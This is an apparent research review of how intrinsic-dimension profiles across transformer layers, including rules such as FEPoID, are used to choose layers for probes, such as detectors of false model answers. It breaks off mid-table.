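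Word frequencies are uneven in ordinary text, so hundreds of the 10,000 texts may end in "the" while most nouns appear as the last word only once or twice. Some points will therefore have neighbours from their own cluster and others won't. Osman and colleagues suggest measuring the fraction of each point's near neighbours whose texts end in the same word. If a late peak appears just as this fraction drops, and it moves or disappears when the scale changes, it is probably an artefact and a researcher should leave it out when marking peaks.

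### Marking where the peak starts and ends

Cheng and colleagues locate the peak by starting from the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension. The peak ends at the first inflection point after that layer, where the curve stops steepening and starts to level off. To find where the peak begins, they move back from the maximum and stop at the last layer whose dimension is still at least as high as at the end of the peak.

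The invented profile peaks at layer 9 and falls most steeply between layers 11 and 12, so the inflection point lies between those two layers. If layer 12 is the end, with a value of 16.5, the onset is layer 7, because layer 6 has only 15. If layer 11 is the end, with a value of 19, the onset moves to layer 8. A small change in the values after the peak can therefore move the onset, even if the values before the peak stay the same.

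Baroni and colleagues used a slightly different version. They took the nearest inflection point on each side of the maximum, using second differences, which measure how much each step in the curve differs from the one before. On the invented profile, this puts the onset at layer 6.

So the same numbers can give an onset of 6, 7 or 8. A researcher testing an onset rule should fix the convention before looking at how the tool performs, because otherwise they have three chances to pick a good layer. It also helps to decide in advance how to treat a curve with two peaks of similar height, as in OLMo-7B, since a tiny change could make the later peak the maximum and move the choice by many layers.

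### Choices that move or erase the peak

The stored vectors should be the same kind that the tool will use. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in a sequence, while Cheng and colleagues used the last token. The two groups disagreed about which part of the curve matters for meaning, and Cheng and colleagues suggest this difference in method as one possible reason. Averaging mixes the vectors of many positions, so the two methods produce different point clouds, and their profiles may peak at different layers. A layer chosen from averaged vectors may therefore be a poor choice for a probe trained on the last token, and the profile alone would not show the mismatch. Both profiles can be computed from the same run, so checking whether they lead to the same choice of layer takes little extra computation.

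A profile measured on specialised text can have no peak. Baroni and colleagues compared profiles for ordinary Wikipedia passages and for sentences built from templates. For sentences such as "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold", the dimension mostly fell with depth. Small differences in grammar changed the shape. Sentences like "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters" had a clear peak at the same depth as ordinary text, while sentences like "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" did not.

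Task prompts resemble these sentences more than they resemble ordinary text, because they often share a template and end in the same token. If their profile is flat or highest at one of the first layers, the next step is to run ordinary text through the same model. If that produces a normal peak, the prompts caused the unusual profile and the measurement code probably works. Baroni and colleagues used the peak from ordinary text as the reference for all their other profiles.

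The number of worked examples in a prompt also affects the profile. Janapati and Ji (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, estimated TwoNN profiles from the last tokens of 5,000 prompts at a time, with 0 to 20 examples in each prompt. The dimension generally rose as they added examples, then levelled off or fell, usually after 5 to 10. From two examples onwards, the shapes of the profiles correlated strongly with one another in most combinations of model and dataset.

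That is reassuring for prompts with several examples, but it doesn't justify using the same layer for prompts with none. Two curves can also correlate strongly but peak a few layers apart. Researchers should measure the profile with the number of examples they will use in practice, then locate the peak again with a few more and a few fewer. They should also remeasure the profile after fine-tuning, because Janapati and Ji found that fine-tuning changed the dimension most in the later layers, even though they had applied the same kind of update to every layer.

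Reasoning traces can invert the usual dimension profile. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, had models solve school mathematics problems and stored one vector for every generated token. In their main example, from the Qwen3 family, the estimated dimension fell in the middle layers. A rule that picks the layer with the highest estimated dimension would avoid the middle of the network here, whereas on ordinary text it would usually pick a middle or earlier layer.

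The model family doesn't seem to explain this, since Osman and colleagues found a central peak in Qwen3-8B on Wikipedia text. Their main pattern also held with the type of estimator Zhang and colleagues used, so the estimator probably isn't the cause either. That leaves the text and the sampling as possible causes. Each trace supplies many vectors, and consecutive steps have nearly the same context, so a vector's nearest neighbours may be other steps of the same solution. A researcher can check this by keeping one random step from each trace and estimating the profile again. If the dip remains, it is more likely to reflect how the model represents reasoning.

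Storing every token of ordinary text carries a similar risk. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer found that the average cosine similarity between the last tokens of different prompts hardly changed with depth in Llama. Earlier work they cite found that the similarity between tokens within a single prompt rose with depth. A profile from all the tokens therefore mixes variation between texts with variation within them, and long texts count for more. If the peak moves when the researcher limits each text to one random token, the original profile depended on this mixture.

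The final choice is between one estimate for the whole cloud and an average of many local ones. *Less is More* (2025) averages local estimates. For Wikipedia text and several other datasets, it removed duplicate token vectors, took 60,000 of the rest, found the 128 nearest neighbours of each and ran TwoNN on each group. The estimates varied widely between tokens. Some of this variation is noise, since 128 points give a standard error of about 9% of the estimate, but the variation also suggests that different kinds of token have different dimensions.

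When local dimension varies between tokens, the estimate for the whole cloud and the average of the local estimates can pick different layers. TwoNN averages $\ln m$ over all the points, and the expected value of $\ln m$ is $1/d$, so its estimate for the whole cloud is close to the harmonic mean of the local dimensions, which gives more weight to low values. For example, if half the tokens at one layer have dimension 5 and half have dimension 20, the whole-cloud estimate is 8 and the average of the local estimates is 12.5. If all the tokens at another layer have dimension 10, both are 10, so the two methods rank the layers in opposite orders. A histogram of the local estimates at the competing layers would show whether this is happening.

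### Stability across models

With ordinary text and last-token vectors, the central peak has replicated well in newer models. Baroni and colleagues found it in three newly covered models, Gemma-2-9B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen-2.5-14B. The last two also had a second peak in the late layers, as did Pythia-12B. Their study used TwoNN and passages of 100 words, while Cheng and colleagues used GRIDE and sequences of 20 tokens. Both found a central peak in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, so it doesn't depend on one estimator or one length of text. Schulte and Rügamer, who doubt that the estimates track the true dimension, found similar curves in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

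Within one model, the peak's position is fairly stable across collections of ordinary text. Cheng and colleagues found that the peak began at nearly the same layer for novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, although it was lower for the novels. The peak also appeared in Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters. The overall profile was similar, but the peak was higher in the larger model.

The peak's relative depth is much less stable between model families. The main peak of OPT-6.7B starts about ten layers later than in other models with the same number of layers. Researchers therefore can't apply a relative depth from one family to another, and have to measure the profile of the model they are using. The 2026 replications only include models with up to 14 billion parameters, so they don't show where the peak would be in the much larger models that many people now use.

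## Whether to pick the peak or the layers after it

A researcher with a stable profile still has to choose between the peak and the layers after it. Valeriani and colleagues recommend the first minimum after the peak, while Cheng and colleagues place the useful change at the peak itself. In the four 32-layer models whose peak runs from about layer 7 to layer 20, the peak spans about 14 layers, and the first minimum is somewhere beyond layer 20.

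### The case for the first minimum

Valeriani and colleagues compare large transformers to autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a short description and rebuild the input from it. Their protein and image models learned by filling in or continuing their input, so the last layers have to return to surface detail. On this view, the most abstract description should lie between the first and last layers, where the dimension has fallen after the peak.

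To test this, they took each data point's $k$ nearest neighbours at a layer and counted how many had the same label. With $N$ points, labels $y_i$ and neighbours $\mathcal{N}_k(i,\ell)$ at layer $\ell$, the neighbour agreement is

$$A(\ell) = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i,\ell)} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y_j]$$

This score involves no trained classifier. It is high only if the layer's own distances group the points by label.

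For proteins, the label was the superfamily, a group of proteins with a common ancestor and a similar structure. Biologists call members with very different sequences remote homologues. The test used 10,256 sequences from 288 superfamilies with $k = 10$ and left out neighbours from the same family, which are closer relatives and easier to match. The first representation carried no information about remote homology. Agreement then rose through the peak to about 0.8, stayed there along the plateau, and fell to 0.4 at the last layer.

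In another protein model, ProtT5-XL-U50, searching for a protein's nearest relative was about 6% more accurate in a plateau layer than in the last layer, with no extra training. But the plateau is long enough to include the middle layer. The protein results therefore show that the last layer is a poor choice, but they don't show that using the profile to choose a layer is better than simply picking the middle one.

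For images, Valeriani and colleagues used 90,000 photographs from 300 classes and three sizes of Image GPT, a transformer that predicts the next pixel. Agreement with $k = 30$ was highest at a relative depth of about 0.4 in all three models. It reached 0.15 in the smallest, 0.27 in the medium one and 0.35 in the largest, where chance is about 0.003. In the two larger models, the dimension also has its minimum at this depth. The smallest model has no second peak, so the minimum rule has no valley to select. A fixed rule of "40% of the way up" would have worked in all three.

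The only evidence from language is one test on Llama-2-70B. Valeriani and colleagues measured how well neighbours agreed on whether a sentence was positive or negative. Agreement was highest at the first of the profile's two minima, at a relative depth of 0.3. Scores ranged from roughly 0.5 to 0.7 across layers, and guessing between two equally common labels would give 0.5. The researchers call this work preliminary. One model and one property are too little to establish a rule for language models, especially since agreement was lower at the second minimum.

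### The case for the peak

Cheng and colleagues trained probes instead of counting neighbours. Three of their tasks require some grasp of grammar or meaning: detecting whether two adjacent words have swapped places, whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb, and whether two clauses are in the wrong order. Each probe was a small neural network with 200 hidden units. Accuracy generally reached its ceiling within the intrinsic dimension peak and stayed nearly level in later layers. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, so the real probes weren't just memorising their examples.

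Information about the surface of the text showed a different pattern. Accuracy at recovering sentence length began to drop sharply at the start of the peak or just before it. Accuracy at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained fell after the first few layers, then tended to rise again after the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model recovers information about particular words as it prepares to produce the next one.

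They also trained linear probes for two practical tasks, judging 25,000 film reviews as positive or negative and detecting toxicity in 30,588 online comments. Accuracy levelled off within the peak in all five models. Although the dimension profiles came from general text, they gave some information about tasks on other kinds of text.

In most of these models, the peak is wide enough that a probe's accuracy could easily level off inside it by chance. A peak from layer 7 to layer 20 covers 44% of a 32-layer network, so a curve that levelled off at a random layer would often do so within the peak. OPT-6.7B is a harder test because its peak is shorter and later, at about layers 17 to 23. Its probes also reached their ceiling later, and sentence length stayed fairly easy to recover until the peak began. This is the study's best evidence that the profile adds information beyond a fixed-depth rule.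 Always choosing the middle layer would land well inside the peak in the other four models, but in OPT-6.7B it would select layer 16, just before the peak begins.

The same broad match between peak and probe accuracy appeared when Baroni and colleagues ran three grammatical and semantic tasks on their six models.

Cheng and colleagues also report that models with an earlier onset predict the next token better. They measured prediction by surprisal, which is low when the model gives the correct next token a high probability. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, the Spearman rank correlation between onset and surprisal was 0.65 (p = 0.01). Higher peaks also went with lower surprisal, but the evidence was weaker (correlation −0.46, p = 0.09).

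The 15 combinations come from only five models, and the onset barely changes between text collections for any one model, so the effective sample is closer to five. The model with the late onset, OPT-6.7B, is also the oldest. Even a solid correlation of this kind would be little help in choosing a layer, because it compares models, not layers within a model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model that reaches its peak early may predict text well because it has more layers left to refine its prediction, but that doesn't make the onset the best layer in that model.

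### What level accuracy after the peak implies

Let the peak run from layer $a$ to layer $b$, and suppose that a probe's accuracy rises until some layer $s$ inside it and then stays level. The regret of choosing layer $\ell$ is then

$$\text{regret}(\ell)\ \begin{cases} > 0 & \text{if } \ell < a \\ \text{uncertain} & \text{if } a \le \ell < b \\ \approx 0 & \text{if } \ell \ge b \end{cases}$$

The middle case is uncertain because the profile shows where the peak starts and ends but not where $s$ is. A probe at the onset may perform well below the ceiling.

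The onset is therefore a lower bound on depth. If the peak runs from layer 7 to layer 20 in a 32-layer model, the onset rules out the first six layers and leaves 26. There is no best layer beyond $s$, and small differences in a sweep would mostly be noise. A cautious researcher who trusted this picture would choose a layer near the end of the peak, where accuracy should already have levelled off.

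The first minimum comes after the end of the peak, so probe accuracy there should also be at the ceiling. For trained probes on tasks like these, both readings therefore lead to layers with nearly the same accuracy, and they differ mainly over where the information first becomes available. The middle layer will often be good enough too. The onset is most useful in a model like OPT-6.7B, where it would indicate that the middle layer may be slightly too early.

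The lower bound applies only to properties that the model has to work out from the whole text. A probe for sentence length should use a layer before the peak. Probes for bias and hidden instructions sometimes did best at layer 1 or 2, so they are likely exceptions too. A researcher who used the onset to shorten a sweep would probably have missed those layers.

The arrangement of the points also keeps changing after the peak, even while the probes' accuracy stays the same. Cheng and colleagues measured how well each layer's nearest neighbours predict which points are close together in later layers. The number of following layers that a layer predicted closely dipped at the peak. These changes may not matter to a classifier that reads one property, but they can alter the results of any method that compares whole vectors, such as a search for similar texts.

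### Why the two studies may disagree

The scoring method is probably an important part of the explanation, and Cheng and colleagues suggest it as one possible reason. A linear probe can learn to ignore directions unrelated to the label, but neighbour agreement gives every direction full weight in the distance, so unrelated variation can hide information about the label.

Suppose a layer's points form two classes with centres 2 units apart, and each class has a variance of 1 in each of $d$ independent directions. The average squared distance is $2d$ between two points from the same class and $2d + 4$ between two points from different classes. With six dimensions, about as many as on the protein plateau, these averages are 12 and 16, so points from the other class are a third farther away in squared distance. With 30 dimensions, close to the peak of the largest protein model, they are 60 and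 64, a difference of only 7%, so more of a point's nearest neighbours come from the other class. Given enough training data, a linear probe classifies about 84% of points correctly in both cases, because it projects them onto the line between the two centres, which removes the variation in the other directions.

This example is idealised, since the extra dimensions at a real peak may carry information about the label. But it shows how, even if both layers hold the same information about the label, neighbour agreement could be higher in the valley while trained probes perform equally well at both layers. The dimension estimate also comes from distances between near neighbours, so it isn't fully independent of the neighbour agreement it is supposed to predict.

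A second difference is whether the vectors are averaged over tokens or taken from the last token. The last token's vector has to help predict the next token as well as carry information about the text. Valeriani and colleagues found that averaging lowered the estimated dimension but kept the hump in the profile. However, they tested this in a convolutional image classifier, averaging over positions in an image, so the result is weak evidence about averaging over tokens in a language model.

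The training objective explains less. The protein models learned to fill in masked letters, while Image GPT learned next-item prediction, as language models do, yet both had their best neighbour agreement after the peak. The type of data could matter more. Proteins use an alphabet of about 20 letters, and the protein test covered only one kind of relationship between proteins, while language supports many different tasks. But data is unlikely to be the whole reason, because both groups tested sentiment in language models and reached different conclusions.

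The two groups may also be describing some of the same layers. The first minimum in Llama-2-70B is at a relative depth of 0.3, and the peak in the four models with early peaks runs from about 0.2 to 0.6. A valley in one model's profile can therefore be at the same depth as the peak in another's, so comparing studies by the names "peak" and "minimum" can exaggerate the disagreement.

Testing one model would be enough to separate the first two explanations. A researcher could collect both averaged and last-token vectors in a single run, then score each set with neighbour agreement and with a probe. Neither group tried all four combinations. If neighbour agreement favoured the valley for both kinds of vector while probe scores stayed level, the scoring method would be responsible. In that case, the valley would suit similarity search, and any layer late in the peak or beyond it would suit a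 trained probe.

### When answers become readable

Joshi and colleagues used the logit lens, which requires no training, to estimate what the model itself would answer if it stopped at each layer. They multiplied the residual stream at each layer by the matrix that the model uses at the end to score possible next tokens, then checked whether the correct option scored highest.

Answers usually became readable after the peak. On COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, the Llama models had a sharp peak in the MLP outputs, and accuracy jumped as the dimension fell again. Joshi and colleagues write that the sharpest rise in accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, always followed the peak, but they also describe the science questions as having a flatter profile and a steady rise in accuracy.

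In the larger Pythia models, by contrast, accuracy on short sums began to rise just after the residual stream's dimension reached a minimum, which the paper calls a reverse peak. A rule based on either the maximum or the minimum would therefore fit only one of these sets of results. The two curves also describe different activations, since the clear peaks were in the MLP outputs and the minimum was in the residual stream.

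The logit lens can find the answer only once it is in the form that the model's output matrix reads. A trained probe can learn a different form, so it may find the answer several layers earlier. The results therefore fit both earlier studies. Information about meaning could become available during the peak, as Cheng and colleagues found, and the model could turn it into a particular answer afterwards. Joshi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

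Different kinds of grammar also affect intrinsic dimension at different depths. Baroni and colleagues compared sentences that join clauses with "and" to sentences that nest them with "that", as in "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting". Nested sentences had the higher dimension, and the gap typically opened at or just before the peak. For sentences with a clause inserted between subject and verb, the extra dimension appeared earlier and had usually gone by the peak. These are differences in dimension, not in probe accuracy, but they make it less likely that the same point in the dimension profile gives the right layer for every grammatical property.

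### Brain activity at the peak and after it

Researchers also compare language models with the brain, usually by fitting a linear map from a layer's representations to recorded brain activity. This is close to training a linear probe with brain signals as the labels, so it is another test of where useful information is easiest to read. In two studies from 2026, the best layers fall at slightly different places on the intrinsic dimension profile.

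*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* finds that the layers that best predict brain activity are at or near the peak in intrinsic dimension. The recordings came from three people who listened to stories in a brain scanner and nine people with electrodes on the brain who listened to a podcast. The highest-dimensional layer and the best-predicting layer were usually the same or one apart, and the largest gap was five layers, in a 40-layer model. For the scanner recordings, the correlation across layers between dimension and prediction was at least 0.82 in five of the six language models, but only 0.33 in the sixth, Pythia-160M.

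The study also shows that this match develops during training. The peak of Pythia-6.9B moved between layers before settling at layer 13. The best layer ended up at 13 for the scanner data and 12 for the electrode data. The architecture didn't change, so it can't explain the match by itself. In this model, the peak was closer to the best layer for both datasets than the middle layer, 16, was.

*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) finds the best layers just after the peak. Eight people looked at photographs in a scanner, and the researchers used captions of the photographs to predict activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The two best models were text embedders, which are language models trained further to represent the meaning of whole texts. Layers 26 to 29 of Qwen3 Embedding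 and 31 to 35 of KaLM Embedding predicted this activity best, immediately after each model's last stretch of high dimension. The same layers also best matched people's judgements of which pictures were alike.

Bavaresco and colleagues found that the best layer depended on the brain area, even within the same data. They compared distances between captions at each layer with distances between patterns of brain activity. In Qwen3 Embedding, the match was best at layer 24 for face and body areas and at layer 31 for place areas. In KaLM Embedding, it was best between layers 24 and 34 for face and body areas and at layer 46 for place areas. Layers that matched the face and body areas well matched the place areas very poorly. Any rule that picks one layer from the profile would therefore have missed the best layer for at least one of these areas.

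The two studies differ in their models, their texts and the parts of the brain they cover. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* measured dimension on 10,000 unrelated snippets at a time from the Pile, while Bavaresco and colleagues measured it on 5,436 captions, six for each of 906 photographs. A caption's nearest neighbours may often be the other captions of the same photograph, which could affect the estimate in the same way as repeated final words.

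"At the peak" and "just after the peak" may also be too close to tell apart. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* reports where the peak falls when the neighbourhood size, or scale, is halved or doubled:

| Model | Layers | Middle layer | Peak at chosen scale | Peak at half the scale | Peak at double the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 12 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
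| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| OPT-13B | 40 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 23 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 16 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

In two of the six models, the peak stays on the same layer across scales. In Pythia-410M it moves between layers 11 and 16 because the top of the curve is nearly flat, so a best layer at 14 would be after the peak at one scale and before it at another. Models like OPT-1.3B and Pythia-6.9B are better suited to comparing the peak with a fixed middle layer, because their peaks are stable and three layers from the middle, on opposite sides.

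### From coincidence to a choice of layer

Many quantities in a transformer rise during the first half of the network, so two rising together is not strong evidence that they are linked. The late peak of OPT-6.7B and the moving peak of Pythia-6.9B are stronger evidence, because in both the useful layers shifted with the peak. Even this isn't enough to recommend a specific layer, because a landmark such as the peak could be close to the best layer in every model and still be no better a choice than the middle layer if performance hardly changes between the two layers.

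Baroni and colleagues ran the closest thing to a causal test of the peak. They removed one layer at a time, feeding the output of the layer before it into the layer after it, and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. For sentences with joined or nested clauses, removing layers in the peak caused a clear dip in this count in four of six models. In Qwen-2.5-14B the dip came just after the peak, and only for nested sentences. In Gemma-2-9B it came late in the peak and was stronger for joined clauses. The two other types of sentence pair showed no dip at any particular layer, apart from strong effects at the first and last layers.

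Baroni and colleagues call this a proof of concept and say that a mechanism is still missing. The experiment also doesn't directly test which layer is best for a probe. Removing layer 12 deletes only what that layer adds to the residual stream, whereas a probe at layer 12 reads everything that layers 1 to 12 have written. A layer could make a vital contribution that is easiest to read several layers later, or add almost nothing and still be an excellent place for a probe. Removing a layer also changes the stream's content along with its dimension, so the experiment doesn't show that the change in dimension caused the damage.

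High dimension alone doesn't make a layer useful. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* tests this with random features, which assign a random vector to each word and pass it through a fixed mathematical function. Raising their dimension beyond 150 hardly improved how well they predicted brain activity, and the correlation levelled off at about 0.04. The best layers of the trained models had a lower dimension but reached correlations above 0.1. The paper concludes that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language. A separate experiment also supports this, because fine-tuning one layer of a speech model to predict brain activity better raised both the layer's dimension and how much information about meaning probes could read from it.

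The missing experiment would change the dimension and as little else as possible. Cheng and colleagues suggest constraining the dimension of different layers while the model processes language. A researcher could train copies of a small model with a penalty on dimension at the layers where the peak normally forms, then run a full probe sweep on each copy. If the peak moved to later layers and probe accuracy also levelled off later, that would support a real connection between the two. If the peak disappeared and the probes did just as well at the same layers, the peak would be only a marker that happens to appear in normally trained models.

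A marker can still be good enough for choosing a layer if it keeps working in new models and on new tasks. Researchers can test this without any intervention by comparing the regret from choosing a layer by the marker with the regret from choosing the middle layer, in models where the two are far apart. Models like Llama-3-8B are less useful for this comparison because their middle layer is already inside a broad peak.

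## Choosing a probe layer by the first dimension peak

Wang and colleagues developed a rule called First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension (FEPoID), which picks a probe layer from the dimension profile. The rule chooses the layer at the first substantial peak, skipping small early bumps and ignoring any later peak near the output. They compared it with six other selection rules and tested it mainly on detecting false answers, in models from two families whose middle layer is already a strong choice.

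### The detection task

A language model first answers a question. The researchers run the question and answer through the model together, take the vector of the answer's last token at one layer, and give it to a small neural network that predicts whether the answer is false. They train only this small network.

The experiments used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, and two smaller Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Three of the five question sets (CoQA, SQuAD and PsiLoQA) include a passage that contains the answer, while HotpotQA and TriviaQA give only the question. An answer that matched the reference exactly counted as correct, and another language model judged the rest. Each question set supplied 9,000 training examples, 1,000 validation examples and between 7,405 and 10,000 test examples. The two instruction-tuned models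 also wrote summaries of documents, and the probe had to detect the incorrect ones.

Three of the six competing rules use no labels:

- **Highest ID** picks the layer with the highest TwoNN estimate.
- **RankMe** picks the layer whose variation spreads over the most directions.
- **Curvature** picks the layer where the path from each token's vector to the next bends least.

The other three use the labels:

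- **Validation loss** trains a probe at every layer and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the validation data.
- **Relative gradient norm** picks the layer where the gradient of the probe's loss is largest compared with the probe's weights.
- **Signal-to-noise ratio** picks the layer where the gradients are most consistent across examples.

The validation-loss rule is almost an ordinary layer sweep. The main difference is that a sweep would normally select the layer by the reported score, which here is AUROC. The paper also compares FEPoID with the last layer and the oracle layer.

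### The first-peak rule

FEPoID has one setting, the look-ahead window $w$. Let $d_\ell$ be the estimated dimension at layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers.

1. Estimate $d_\ell$ at every layer with TwoNN.
2. Mark each local maximum, meaning a layer with a higher estimate than its neighbours. These are the candidate peaks.
3. For each candidate, starting with the shallowest, find the end of its window, $e = \min(\ell + w, L)$.
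4. Discard the candidate if both of these conditions hold:

$$d_\ell < d_e \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_{\ell+1} < d_{\ell+2} < \dots < d_e$$

5. Choose the shallowest candidate that remains. If none remains, choose the shallowest candidate of all.

The first condition means the curve has climbed above the candidate by the end of the window. The second means the curve rose at every step after the initial dip. Together they describe a small bump on the way up to a larger peak.

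Wang and colleagues based the rule on a pattern they saw across models and datasets. The dimension peaked in the intermediate layers and often peaked again near the output, usually at a higher value. They suggest that at the first peak the model represents the meaning of the text, which a detector of false answers needs. They suggest that near the output the model is preparing to produce the next token, so details about individual words return and raise the dimension without helping the detector.

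Some earlier evidence fits this account. Cheng and colleagues' probes often became better again at identifying individual words after the main peak. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.85 between a layer's dimension and how well that layer predicts brain activity. It also reports a shift towards next-token prediction after the peak.

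The explanation of the late peak is less secure. Cheng and colleagues didn't analyse that peak, and it was lower than the first in four of their five models. It may be higher in Wang and colleagues' newer study because they measured dimension differently. They used the ends of answers to templated prompts and TwoNN's very small neighbourhoods, while Cheng and colleagues used snippets of ordinary text and larger neighbourhoods. Training probes for surface details at both peaks would test the explanation.

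An older rule, from *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024), selects the layer just after the one with the highest dimension, because detection performance followed the dimension curve with a delay of one or two layers. In the paper's Llama-2 models, the dimension rose in the first few layers and then gradually fell, so the maximum was in the early peak. If a model has a late peak higher than the early one, the same rule selects a layer close to the output.

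### The rules on one invented profile

Consider a 12-layer model with this profile:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated dimension | 8 | 10 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 17 |

The candidate peaks are layers 2, 6 and 11. With $w = 3$, the window for layer 2 ends at layer 5. The dimension rises at every step from layer 3 to layer 5 (9, 12, 15) and ends above layer 2's value of 10, so FEPoID discards layer 2. The window for layer 6 ends at layer 9, where the dimension is 12, which is lower than at layer 6, so FEPoID keeps layer 6 and selects it.

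| Rule | Selected layer |
|---|---|
| FEPoID with $w = 3$ | 6 |
| Fixed middle layer | 6 |
| First minimum after the main peak | 9 |
| Highest ID | 11 |
| Layer after the highest ID | 12 |
| Last layer | 12 |

The minimum rule, which Valeriani and colleagues proposed, needs a filter too. Without one, it would stop at layer 3, just after the small bump.

FEPoID and the fixed middle-layer rule both select layer 6 here, so a good score at that layer would support them equally. It would show that layer 6 is better than layer 11, but not that estimating the dimension was necessary to find it.

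### Detection scores

These are the average AUROC scores over the five question sets, with the probe reading the last token of the full answer:

| Selection rule | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B base | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.790 | 0.754 | 0.706 |
| Validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.754 | 0.711 |
| Curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.770 | 0.720 | 0.702 |
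| Highest ID | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.648 |
| RankMe | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.701 | 0.670 | 0.610 |
| Relative gradient norm | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.724 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.632 | 0.615 | 0.636 |

FEPoID beats the highest-ID rule by 0.03 to 0.06 in every model. The two rules score the same in eight of the 25 combinations of model and question set, presumably because they picked the same layer, and FEPoID does better in the other 17. The largest difference is on TriviaQA with the base Llama-3.1-8B, where FEPoID scores 0.814 against 0.618 for the highest-ID rule. Wang and colleagues found that the highest dimension on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and PsiLoQA was often in very late layers, where the detector worked less well, so ignoring the late peak is worthwhile for this task.

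Across the five models, choosing the layer by FEPoID gives an average AUROC less than 0.002 higher than choosing it by validation loss. With 10,000 test examples, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.005, so these results don't show which rule is better. FEPoID is still useful because it matches a nearly full layer sweep without needing validation labels.

FEPoID did better by a clearer margin on the summaries. Its average AUROC was 0.608 for Llama and 0.771 for Mistral, compared with 0.591 and 0.712 when the layer was chosen by validation loss. The largest difference, 0.761 against 0.694 for Mistral on CNN/Daily Mail news articles, is too large to be test-set noise. Part of the reason may be that loss depends on the exact probabilities a probe assigns, while AUROC depends only on how it ranks the examples, so the layer with the lowest loss may not have the highest AUROC. A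 sweep that selected by validation AUROC might have done better, and it would be a fairer comparison.

The older rule did badly on the new models. Yin and colleagues score each answer by the dimension around its vector, without training a probe, on the theory that false answers have a higher dimension. Their best version averaged 0.746 on Llama-2-7B over four question sets. In the newer comparison, the method averaged 0.530 for Llama and 0.558 for Mistral, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. It uses a different layer and a different detector from FEPoID, so the low scores can't be attributed entirely to its choice of layer.

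### Distance from the best layer

Wang and colleagues plot FEPoID's regret, which is the gap between its score and the oracle layer's, and describe the layers it chooses as close to the best. Their tables also give a lower bound on the regret. All seven rules use the same kind of probe, so if another rule scored higher than FEPoID on the same data, FEPoID's regret is at least the difference between the two scores.

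On full answers, FEPoID was best or tied for best in 16 of the 25 combinations. In the other nine, its layer scored 0.0005 to 0.0345 below the best layer picked by any rule. The largest gap was on TriviaQA with the instruction-tuned Llama, where validation loss gave a layer scoring 0.786 and FEPoID gave one scoring 0.752. The average gap over all 25 combinations is about 0.004. The true regret may be higher, since the best layer could be one that no rule picked.

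The paper also uses linear probes in Llama-3.1-8B to compare the layer that FEPoID selected with the three layers on either side, on eight tasks. Five of these are the question sets. The other three are detecting a random word substituted into a sentence, sorting news articles by topic, and sorting Wikipedia descriptions by the type of thing described.

| Task | Selected layer | Best of the seven | Worst of the seven |
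|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.811 | 0.813 | 0.751 |
| SQuAD | 0.858 | 0.858 | 0.782 |
| HotpotQA | 0.779 | 0.779 | 0.757 |
| TriviaQA | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.847 |
| PsiLoQA | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.792 |
| Substituted word | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.817 |
| News topic | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.983 |
| Type of thing described | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.775 |

The selected layer is never more than 0.0021 below the best of the seven. But on three tasks, all seven layers are within 0.01 of one another, so almost any choice would have looked good.

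The curves are also less regular than the paper's description, in which performance falls on both sides of the selected layer. On PsiLoQA, the score drops from 0.885 at the selected layer to 0.792 at the next one, then recovers to 0.873 two layers later. The test set has 8,103 examples, too many for sampling error to explain a swing of that size, so the individual probes may have trained unstably. Retraining them with several random seeds would show whether the selected layer's lead is real. The check also can't rule out a better layer more than three layers away.

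### The effect of shorter answers

The paper's largest improvements come from a second change, unrelated to the profile. Wang and colleagues cut each answer at the end of its first sentence and took the vector there. The instruction-tuned Llama often kept writing up to the 30-token limit. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, it answered no, then described both as American and concluded that the answer was yes. A vector taken at the last token of such an answer is a poor representation of the model's original claim.

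The next table separates the two changes. Each score is an average over the five question sets.

| Model | Highest ID, full answer | FEPoID, full answer | Highest ID, first sentence | FEPoID, first sentence |
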